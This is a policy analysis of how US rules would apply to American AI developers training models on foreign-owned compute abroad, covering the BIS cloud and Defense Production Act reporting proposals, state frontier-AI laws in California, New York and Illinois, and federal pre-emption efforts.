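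The presidents had the most freedom to cover the American developer's lease from the Norwegian company, provided they put the duty on the developer and tied it to a foreign threat. A requirement to report only the lease and the security of the weights would probably survive a court challenge, although no court has ruled on a similar requirement. Trump had no reason to consider one in 2021, when he was concerned with hackers renting servers. Biden chose to get the information under the Defense Production Act instead, so whether the American developer in Norway had to report depended on a duty that he never finished putting into regulation.

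## American developers' contracts with foreign-owned data centres

American AI companies rent computing power abroad from non-American companies. The clearest current example is OpenAI's contract with Firmus, an Australian company, for capacity at two sites in Malaysia. Firmus has not finished those sites, and much of the other foreign-owned capacity that American companies have signed for isn't running either. No public evidence shows that an American company has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on a foreign company's cluster abroad to avoid a US rule.

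### OpenAI and Firmus in Malaysia

Firmus announced its deal with OpenAI on 8 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*, the contract runs for several years and takes Firmus's total sold capacity, across all customers, past 900 megawatts. The companies have not published OpenAI's share, as Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI s’ancre en Malaisie, Firmus dépasse 900 MW de capacité sous contrat* notes.

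The same article describes the sites as extra capacity for OpenAI's services in Asia-Pacific and beyond. That sounds more like inference (running a trained model to answer users) than training, although the Nvidia chips Firmus plans to install can do both.

Firmus is a foreign person, as is any Malaysian subsidiary it might sign through. The deal therefore belongs in the doubly excluded row of the coverage table, which is for a US developer, a non-US provider and a data centre abroad.

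It is less certain that the cluster will exist. Firmus shelved its stock-market listing in October, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus shelves IPO, eyes private funding* reported, and lost the chance to raise up to US$5.5 billion. According to HeadTopics' *Firmus faces $450,000 daily debt as Nvidia return offers possible rescue*, Firmus had signed five-year deals worth US$19.4 billion in a year when its revenue was US$51 million. Meta is a customer too, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Firmus Do?*

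### OpenAI, Microsoft and Nscale in Norway

OpenAI nearly became a real case of this report's example, an American developer in Norway. In July 2025 it announced a project in Narvik, in northern Norway, with the London company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) gives the original plan as 100,000 Nvidia chips and 230 megawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity.

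OpenAI and Nscale never agreed terms. Microsoft took over the capacity in April 2026 and will rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there from 2027. OpenAI now plans to get its Norwegian computing power from Microsoft. OpenAI told CNBC that this was financially more attractive because an existing contract covers it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026).

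OpenAI originally planned to rent computing capacity in Narvik, Norway, from Nscale, a non-US provider, but now rents it from Microsoft. This puts OpenAI in the coverage table's row for US developers using a US cloud abroad. The cloud proposal would not have required a training report under either arrangement. If BIS had extended the reports to American customers, nobody would have had to report OpenAI's Narvik training runs under the Nscale plan, but Microsoft would have to report them under the current one.

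If Microsoft trained a model for itself on the chips it leases from Nscale in Narvik, neither company would have had to tell the Commerce Department. If Microsoft rented those chips to a French developer, it would have had to report that developer's training run. Microsoft has described the expansion as a way to give its customers access to AI infrastructure in Europe, so it is at least as likely to rent out the chips as to train its own models on them.

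The Narvik cluster would be big enough to matter. It would reach the speed in Biden's interim test, 10^20 operations a second, if each of its 30,000 chips performed

10^20 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^15 operations a second.

Nvidia rates Rubin chips well above that speed in the low-precision format it designed for training. At 10^20 operations a second, the test's 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, though a real run would take longer. Building work for 100 megawatts at Narvik should finish in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*).

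Nscale's second Norwegian site, at Glomfjord, is for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The cloud proposal would have covered neither this contract nor Microsoft's, because Nscale is not an American provider. Chip export controls, by contrast, treat the two customers very differently.

The British equivalents have mostly fallen through. OpenAI paused its plan to rent from Nscale in the UK in April 2026, blaming regulation and energy prices. Microsoft withdrew in October as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after several delays (Røise, 2026, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*). In November it also turned down an option to more than double the size of another Nscale contract (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

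### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is developing a cluster called Stargate UAE with OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle. The plan announced in May 2025 was for a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The cluster is part of a larger campus, planned for five gigawatts, that the American and Emirati governments support.

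Reports differ on the campus's opening date and initial size. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first chips had arrived and 200 megawatts would be running "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A month later, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the first phase at 500 megawatts, due before the end of the year. The smaller figure may refer only to OpenAI's part.

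The ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population, which suggests it would be used for inference. Emirati officials also mention research, so it may be used for training too.

How to classify OpenAI's use of the site depends on contracts that are not public. If G42 rents machines directly to OpenAI, the provider is foreign and the data centre is abroad, as in Malaysia. If Oracle sells the service, OpenAI is using a US cloud abroad. If OpenAI owns the chips and rents only space and power, it has no cloud provider, so the cloud proposal would not apply. OpenAI would not have been reported in any of these cases.

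Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has reserved 50 megawatts in the kingdom for an unnamed American customer. The reservation still depends on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the ratio in the original Narvik plan (230 megawatts for 100,000 chips), 50 megawatts would run roughly 20,000 chips. If the customer is a developer organised in the United States and Humain runs the machines, this is another lease that the rules exclude on two grounds, because the customer is American and the provider is foreign. Elon Musk's xAI also announced a 500-megawatt project with Humain in November 2025, but only as a framework for a future data centre.

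### Foreign-owned data centres in the United States

Nscale's largest disclosed contract with an American developer is for machines in the United States. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion for capacity at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Nebius, a Dutch company, has a similar $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. In August the planning board in Vineland, New Jersey, approved the second phase of the data centre for that contract, according to Scott's *Vineland Planning Board Approves Phase 2 Expansion* (2026).

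Nebius trades on the Nasdaq and Nscale has applied to list its shares in New York, but neither listing would make the parent company a US person under the cloud proposal.

The data centres' location matters more. Companies often hold their American sites through American subsidiaries. If such a subsidiary signed the contract with Anthropic, it would have been a US provider, with all the duties that entails. If the London parent signed, its status would have depended on the meaning of the undefined phrase "located in the United States".

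In Malaysia, Firmus would have had no duties towards any of its customers. The difference would matter to an American developer only if the government extended the reports to American customers. The reports could then cover Anthropic's runs in West Virginia, if Nscale signed through an American subsidiary, but not OpenAI's runs in Malaysia.

Meta's contract with Nebius cannot be classified from the companies' announcements because they do not name the data centres' locations. Any sites in New Jersey would fall in a different row of the coverage table from any in Finland. Meta will take $12 billion of dedicated capacity at several locations from early 2027. Up to $15 billion more depends on how much of its future capacity Nebius sells to other customers, according to MPost's *Nebius Secures $27B AI Infrastructure Agreement With Meta* (2026).

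### The contracts compared

The last column uses the categories from the coverage table. None of the contracts listed would have required a training report, assuming the customer is American and trains its own model.

| Customer and foreign company | Place | Announced size | Reported use | Provider and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Firmus (Australia) | Malaysia | OpenAI's share undisclosed | OpenAI's services | Non-US provider, abroad |
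| Microsoft, Nscale (UK) | Narvik, Norway | More than 30,000 chips | Microsoft's cloud customers, including OpenAI | Non-US provider abroad for Microsoft; US cloud abroad for OpenAI |
| OpenAI, G42 (UAE) | Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt planned | Mainly serving users, it seems | Non-US provider or US cloud, abroad |
| Unnamed US customer, Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Saudi Arabia | 50 megawatts | Unspecified | Non-US provider, abroad |
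| Anthropic, Nscale (UK) | West Virginia | Up to $44.6 billion | Unspecified | US cloud if through a US subsidiary, otherwise non-US provider, in the US |
| Microsoft, Nebius (Netherlands) | New Jersey | $17.4 billion | Unspecified | As for Anthropic |
| Meta, Nebius (Netherlands) | Several unnamed sites | Up to $27 billion | Unspecified | Depends on the site |

Most of this capacity is contracted but not yet in service. At the end of August 2026, Nscale had 461,000 chips in service or under contract, of which about 25,000, or roughly 5 percent, were in service. When it filed for its listing in September, it had no binding financing for its agreements with Anthropic, and Anthropic can cancel part of the deal if Nscale misses a delivery deadline. Nscale has since reported $5.5 billion of debt and warned that it will need more capital (Dina 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

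### Where AI computing power is and who owns it

The available measurements suggest that foreign-owned clusters outside the United States hold a small share of AI computing power. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest.

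Pilz and colleagues estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, because they relied on what owners and journalists had made public. The dataset also predates all the contracts in the table.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu counted the cloud regions where nine large companies offered AI chips for rent. A region is a group of data centres that a provider sells as one location. The three American companies in the sample ran 87 of these regions, about two-thirds of the total. Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies six.

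That count is a poor measure of the leases discussed here. The nine companies did not include Nscale, Nebius, Firmus, G42 or Humain. Each region also counts once, whether it has a few hundred chips or 100,000, and developers leasing a dedicated cluster don't choose it from a public price list.

Neither study shows who rents the machines, which is the bigger problem. A count of clusters in Norway could include one where an American developer is training a model, one that a French company uses to answer customers' questions, and one that is half unused. The studies also don't match clusters to the models trained on them. Developers sometimes name a site, as xAI has with its data centre in Memphis, but they seldom disclose everywhere a model was trained, and a single model may be trained in several data centres.

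### Whether anyone has used the gap

There is no documented case of an American developer training a frontier model abroad to avoid a US rule. The cloud proposal was unlikely to cause one, because it never took effect and gave American developers almost no reason to leave.

Companies have given commercial reasons for their choices. OpenAI chose Microsoft over Nscale in Norway on price. The only developer here to cite regulation was OpenAI, when it retreated from Britain, and it was referring to British rules. These stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, because a company avoiding American oversight would be unlikely to say so. But the contracts don't look like avoidance either, since the largest one with a foreign company is for machines in West Virginia.

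The absence of a documented case is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If OpenAI trained a large model in Malaysia in 2028, only its own staff would be certain to know. Outsiders, probably including Firmus, would have no reliable way to find out unless OpenAI had to report it.

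## Reporting by developers under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration planned to have American developers report their training runs, wherever they rented their chips. In January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were building the largest models, and in September it proposed making the reporting an ongoing requirement. Under that proposal, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commerce Department if it trained a large enough model on Firmus's machines in Malaysia. BIS never issued a final rule.

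The survey and the proposal both relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets the president steer American industry for national defence. Unlike IEEPA, the DPA doesn't require a foreign threat or a foreign interest in property. The government can therefore use it to question a Delaware company whether the company rents computing power in Virginia or in Norway.

### The power to demand information

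Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information from "any person", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Barack Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS.

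The phrase "any person" has no nationality limit, but a court can enforce a subpoena only if the person lives, does business or can be found in its district. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also excuse a survey recipient that has no physical presence in the United States. BIS could therefore probably question a Norwegian cloud company with an office in New York, but if the company had no American presence, BIS could do little more than ask for answers. These limits don't protect the Delaware developer, because an American court can reach it wherever it rents its machines.

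Under the Act, an official must first define the scope and purpose of a BIS inquiry, and BIS must make sure that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate data. If a state already collected the same reports, a developer could try to rely on the second requirement.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum civil fine under IEEPA is at least 25 times as high. A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a company that can afford to lease 100,000 chips. The subpoena is the more useful threat, because a court can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it disobeys.

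BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, and an official who wilfully leaks them faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Private secrecy agreements don't excuse anyone from answering, so the Delaware developer would have to describe the lease to BIS even if its contract with the Norwegian company forbade disclosure.

### From a one-off survey to quarterly reports

BIS issued its AI survey on 26 January 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". Biden's Order 14110 used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security.

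A survey binds only its recipients, so a developer that BIS had not surveyed had no duty to report, and even a company that had answered did not have to send updates. BIS tried to fix both problems by proposing to add section 702.7 to its survey regulations. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and gave the public 30 days to comment.

The duty would fall on a "covered U.S. person". BIS took the definition almost word for word from the cloud proposal's definition of a US person, but wrote "any person (individual) located in the United States". Since a company is not an individual, the added word makes clear that a Norwegian company would not be covered merely because it runs a data centre in Virginia. Steptoe, a law firm, nevertheless told clients that the definition included "entities located within the United States", which is hard to reconcile with the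 text.

A covered US person would have to notify BIS if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations a second, linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second. It would also have to notify BIS if it planned to do either within six months.

Either one would be enough, whereas Order 14110's interim test for foreign customers had required both. The order had also set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second. BIS left out the order's single-site condition, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them could count as one cluster.

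The training threshold applied to "any AI model", whatever its purpose. BIS also defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, which SIIA had asked it to exclude from the cloud proposal. BIS did not say whether developers should add the operations used in fine-tuning to those used in pre-training, which could determine whether a model near the threshold had to be reported.

Notifications would be due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April notification, for example, would include everything planned until 15 October. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

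### What BIS would ask

The notification could be short. BIS would reply with questions, and the developer would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to revise it. The developer would have seven days to answer requests for clarification but could ask for more time.

The questions had to cover these topics, and BIS could add others:

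- training that was under way or planned, and how the developer protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how the developer protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the developer did about them
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

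BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

A cloud provider could seldom have answered these questions, and the cloud proposal required it to report only training runs of which it had "knowledge". A developer would almost certainly know that it was training a model, and its reporting duties in section 702.7 do not use the word "knowledge", although BIS defined it there too.

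### Training on rented machines in Norway

Section 702.7 has no geographical limit on training runs. "United States" appears in it only where BIS defines who is covered. The Delaware developer and its Oslo branch would therefore have had to report a run on the Norwegian company's cluster just as they would a run in Virginia.

BIS's reasons for wanting the reports support this reading. It wanted to know which models American companies could supply to defence contractors, and how safe and secure those models were. An American company can sell a model to the Pentagon regardless of where it trained the model. The presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States would probably not help a developer that trained its model abroad, because the duty is for an American company to report to BIS.

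#### Whether a rented cluster counts

BIS did not define "acquiring", "developing" or "coming into possession", and it did not mention renting. A developer that leases a building full of bare-metal servers for its sole use for three years possesses them much as a tenant possesses a flat, and federal purchasing rules treat a lease as a form of acquisition. However, the cloud company still owns the chips, employs the technicians and controls access to the building. A customer who rents virtual servers by the hour does not possess them in any ordinary sense.

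Long exclusive leases probably should count, because BIS wanted to identify companies that "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop such models, but a developer could plausibly argue that they don't. Microsoft's planned lease of more than 30,000 Rubin chips from Nscale at Narvik would have raised this question, because that cluster should exceed 10^20 operations a second.

If the developer trains a model above the threshold, the answer hardly matters, because the run is reportable anyway. It matters if an American developer uses a large foreign cluster to answer users' questions, as OpenAI seems to plan in Malaysia, or to train many smaller models. In those cases the cluster would be the only thing to report, and its foreign owner would have no duty to report it.

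Biden's order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, while section 702.7 covers "coming into possession" of one. A company that had owned its cluster for years might argue that it did not have to notify BIS, though the preamble suggests BIS wanted to be notified of those clusters too.

#### Whether the developer must give the location

Order 14110 required Commerce to collect information on the "existence and location" of large clusters, and BIS repeated this in its preamble. But the list of topics in section 702.7 omits location, and neither the order nor the proposal required companies to report where training runs took place. BIS could therefore have learned that the Delaware company was training a large model without learning that the machines were in Norway.

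BIS could easily have asked where training took place, since the list of topics was not exhaustive. Its ordinary industry surveys already include sections on a company's facilities and suppliers. A developer would also find it hard to explain how it physically protected its training without mentioning the building.

#### Subsidiaries

As in the cloud proposal, the definition includes foreign branches but does not mention foreign subsidiaries. Steptoe inferred that the rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries, which is the natural reading.

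However, the trigger is "conducting" a training run, not signing a contract for machines. Suppose the Delaware developer's Irish subsidiary leases the machines from the Norwegian company, but the developer's own engineers in California run the training. The Delaware company would then arguably be conducting the run and have to report it. To avoid reporting, it would also have to move the work to Ireland, with a team to do it, which is a much bigger step than registering a company there.

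The same word has the opposite effect for the Brazilian developer with a Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary is a covered US person and would have to report any run it conducted. If it only signed the lease and the engineers in São Paulo did the training, the Brazilian parent would be conducting the run and would not have to report it. Since the American cloud might also have treated the Delaware customer as exempt, this arrangement could have fallen outside both proposals.

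Read literally, the definition covers an American engineer who works for a foreign developer, because individual US citizens are covered US persons. But BIS can't have meant to collect reports from such employees, since it expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

The table applies section 702.7 to a run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster faster than 10^20 operations a second.

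| Who conducts the run, and on whose machines | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware developer, American cloud in Virginia or Norway | Developer reports | American cloud reports |
| Delaware developer, Norwegian company in Norway | Developer reports | Nobody reports, unless renting counts |
| Irish subsidiary with its own engineers, Norwegian company in Norway | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
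| Brazilian developer, American cloud in Virginia | Nobody reports under this proposal; the cloud proposal covered it | American cloud reports |

### How large a run of 10^26 operations is

Suppose the Delaware developer rents 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model on sale since 2022, and uses all of them for one training run. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs, so assume that they average 35 percent of that peak over the whole run. Together they perform

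10^5 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second,

and 10^26 operations take

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.86 × 10^6 seconds, or about 33 days.

The result depends heavily on the 35 percent figure. At 25 percent the run takes 46 days, and at 50 percent it takes 23. The threshold is "more than" 10^26 operations, so the developer would have to report if training continued past that point.

The cluster's peak is 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second. This equals BIS's threshold, and only faster clusters are reportable, so this one isn't. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 0.99 × 10^15 in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. By that measure, the developer would need roughly 101,000 chips to cross the threshold.

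The H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which some developers also use for training. BIS excluded "sparsity", a mode that speeds up the chip by skipping zeros, but it didn't specify a number format. If 8-bit speed counts, a little over 50,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold, and the 100,000-chip cluster reaches nearly twice the threshold speed. BIS would have had to settle this before anyone could be sure which clusters were covered. The run threshold doesn't have this problem, since it counts operations actually performed. BIS specified only that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

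A developer could also cross the training-run threshold on a cluster well below the cluster threshold. With 50,000 H100s at the same 35 percent utilization, the run would take about 66 days.

A 33-day training run can finish before the developer's next quarterly report is due. If the developer decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May, it would finish on 3 June but would not have to notify BIS until 15 July. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so it might not describe its security until mid-August, ten weeks after training ended. The six-month forecast would cover most runs, because a developer is unlikely to rent 100,000 chips on ten days' notice. But a developer that already holds a long lease can change its plans quickly, and faster chips make runs shorter.

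### Whether the power stretches that far

BIS usually uses the DPA to study an industry's capacity. In November 2026, for example, the Department of War and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defence, according to Newsroom America. A Federal Register notice lists the frequency of mandatory section 705 surveys as "On Occasion". Requiring a company to report every quarter for as long as it trains large models, and to include tests of whether those models help people make weapons, looks more like safety regulation than a study of capacity.

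BIS argued that defence contractors were starting to build AI into aircraft, intelligence equipment and security software, so the government needed to know whether American models were available, reliable and hard to sabotage. This is a convincing reason to ask developers about security and reliability. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry for hostile groups that might use AI models to develop weapons. That danger is real, but it is less closely connected to industrial capacity.

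The wording of the statute favours BIS. The power "includes" industry studies but is not limited to them, and the Act leaves the president to judge what is necessary. Congress has also widened the Act's purposes by broadening its definition of "national defense", according to Congressional Research Service testimony (Levin, 2025). The current definition includes homeland security.

Critics object to that widening. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But he mainly criticizes subsidies, and a reporting requirement costs much less than a subsidy and doesn't distort markets.

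A court would probably have let BIS ask whether a developer was doing a training run, how large it was and how the weights were secured. It is less certain that a court would have let BIS demand red-team results on biological weapons. Since 2024 federal courts have interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so BIS could not have counted on a court accepting its reading of the Act, although Congress expressly gave the president discretion here.

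### Thresholds and burden

Computing power is a poor measure of danger because developers get better results from the same number of operations every year. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations can therefore be more capable than an older one trained with more. The threshold also started very high, and BIS acknowledged that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were over either threshold.

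BIS could reply that a rule requiring six months' notice needs a measure developers can estimate in advance. Before training, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use, but it can't know what the model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. The threshold determined only who had to notify BIS, and BIS could then ask those developers about their models' actual abilities.

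BIS also expected to update the figures. Because it had written them into the regulation, changing them would normally have required another proposal and round of comments. That process is slower than issuing interpretive rules, as BIS planned to do under the cloud proposal, but it is fairer to the companies concerned. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objection to binding conditions without public comment would not have applied.

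The reporting burden was modest compared with that of the cloud proposal. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies (83 per quarter). The actual burden could easily be higher, because BIS could add questions and request any number of clarifications. But the companies would all have been large, and Steptoe pointed out that the reporting proposal would only let BIS collect information, not require a company to change anything.

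Developers had more reason to worry about their secrets being stored in one place. BIS would have held descriptions of how every leading American lab guarded its weights, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The criminal penalty for leaks deters officials but does not deter hackers. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and was still asking commenters how to collect and store it.

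The proposal also depended on companies reporting honestly. Nobody in Norway would have had to confirm what the Delaware company reported, and American inspectors have no authority there without the Norwegian government's consent. The threat of prison gives executives a reason to tell the truth, but BIS would have needed some other way to discover a false report.

### After Order 14110

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports. There is no public sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has finalized its proposed developer-reporting rule, and the BIS copy of its survey regulations ends at section 702.6.

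Trump did not revoke Executive Order 13603, the older order that delegates the Defense Production Act power. BIS could therefore send American developers another survey under the existing regulations, asking which clusters they rent abroad, from whom and for what. It would not need a new rule or a new order about AI. The survey would bind only the companies that received it.

The Trump administration has invoked the Act for minerals and energy, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a plan to spend $150 million under it on petrol and diesel production. But the administration doesn't seem to want to use the Act on AI developers.

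#### An Act that keeps expiring

The Act lapses unless Congress renews it. It expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

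In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December and extends the "defense production" authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. The Defense Production Act probably now expires on 11 December too, because a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) places the section extending it next to other programmes that run to that date. At the end of November Congress had still not agreed on funding beyond then. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another stopgap was the most likely outcome.

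The power to collect information might outlast the Act. Section 4555 lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Congress did not include section 4555 in the short list of provisions that survive the Act's expiry, but a court would probably honour the two-year clause, because it would be pointless if the section expired with the rest of the Act. However, the power exists to administer the Act, so it is hard to see how BIS could use it to start a new programme of AI reports after the Act had lapsed.

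The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the Act for longer, until September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Its main changes concern loans, critical minerals and who in the government makes decisions. The government would also gather more information, but mostly about how federal agencies use the Act. The bill would again broaden the definition of national defence, to emphasise public health, which might slightly help a future administration defend asking developers about biological weapons.

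#### Bills aimed at developers

Congress could also impose a duty on developers without the DPA, which would end the argument over industrial surveys. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, which is much more demanding than anything BIS proposed. The duty depends on the developer and the model, so leasing computing power in Norway should make no difference.

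The annual defence bill is a more likely route for a narrower measure, because it passes every year and has already included one extension of the DPA. The House passed its 2027 bill in July 2026, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists AI, in general terms, among the subjects the two chambers still have to negotiate.

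## Laws that follow the developer or the model wherever training happens

The Delaware developer can train a model in Norway today without telling the federal government, but it still has duties under other laws. California regulates companies that train very large models, wherever they train them. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU regulates the developer if it offers its model there.

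These laws mostly concern how a developer manages the risks of its models. A government would learn a lot about the developer's safety tests from the required filings, but might never learn which country the training computers were in.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS proposed in 2024.

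The definition does not mention the developer's nationality, who owns the machines or where they are. The BIS proposal would not have covered an Irish subsidiary that trained such a model with its own engineers, but California's law treats it as a frontier developer. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, while BIS had left unclear whether it would. A developer that pre-trains a model in Virginia and finishes it in Norway must add the computing from both.

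Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model upon release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates, have additional duties. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and report risk assessments to the state. These assessments cover the dangers of using a model inside the company, and developers must normally submit a summary every three months.

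A newcomer becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts its first large training run, because having "initiated" the run is enough. It does not have to announce the run, so the first document it publishes about the model may be the one that accompanies its release.

*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from the legislation tracker MultiState, notes that California's law has no clause limiting it to models connected with the state. But California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct that happens entirely outside California. That presumption would do little to help the Delaware developer, whose offices are in California. A Texas company that trained in Norway and never offered its model to Californians would have a better argument that the law does not apply to it.

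### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, but it applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState thinks this wording could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade across their borders.

The RAISE Act's wording also means that it may never apply to a model a developer keeps for its own use, unless a team in New York helped to build it. If the Delaware developer's engineers are in California and its chips are in Norway, the model has no connection with New York until New Yorkers can use it.

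New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Large developers must also send New York confidential quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, as PolicyRisk notes. They must file a disclosure statement about themselves, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but the list won't show what they are training.

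The Illinois law, SB 315, has the same 72-hour deadline. Large developers must also give the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks of their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both maximums are far higher than the fine for ignoring a BIS survey.

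Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because developers will deploy their models in all of them. This argument is convincing for released models but less so for unreleased ones.

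### Whether Washington will override the state laws

No federal statute pre-empts these laws as of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Trump administration's attempts to override them by other means. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a safety report to California does not seem to conflict with any federal scheme.

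Congress could override the states, and the leading House bill originally went far towards doing so. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those subjects cover most of what the three states require. The word "new" might spare laws already in force, but a developer would surely argue otherwise.

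The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Its Republican sponsor has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill lapses unless it passes before 3 January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic House, and Trump could still veto it. At a panel in December, a Utah legislator criticised a three-year pre-emption provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act, calling three years "a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

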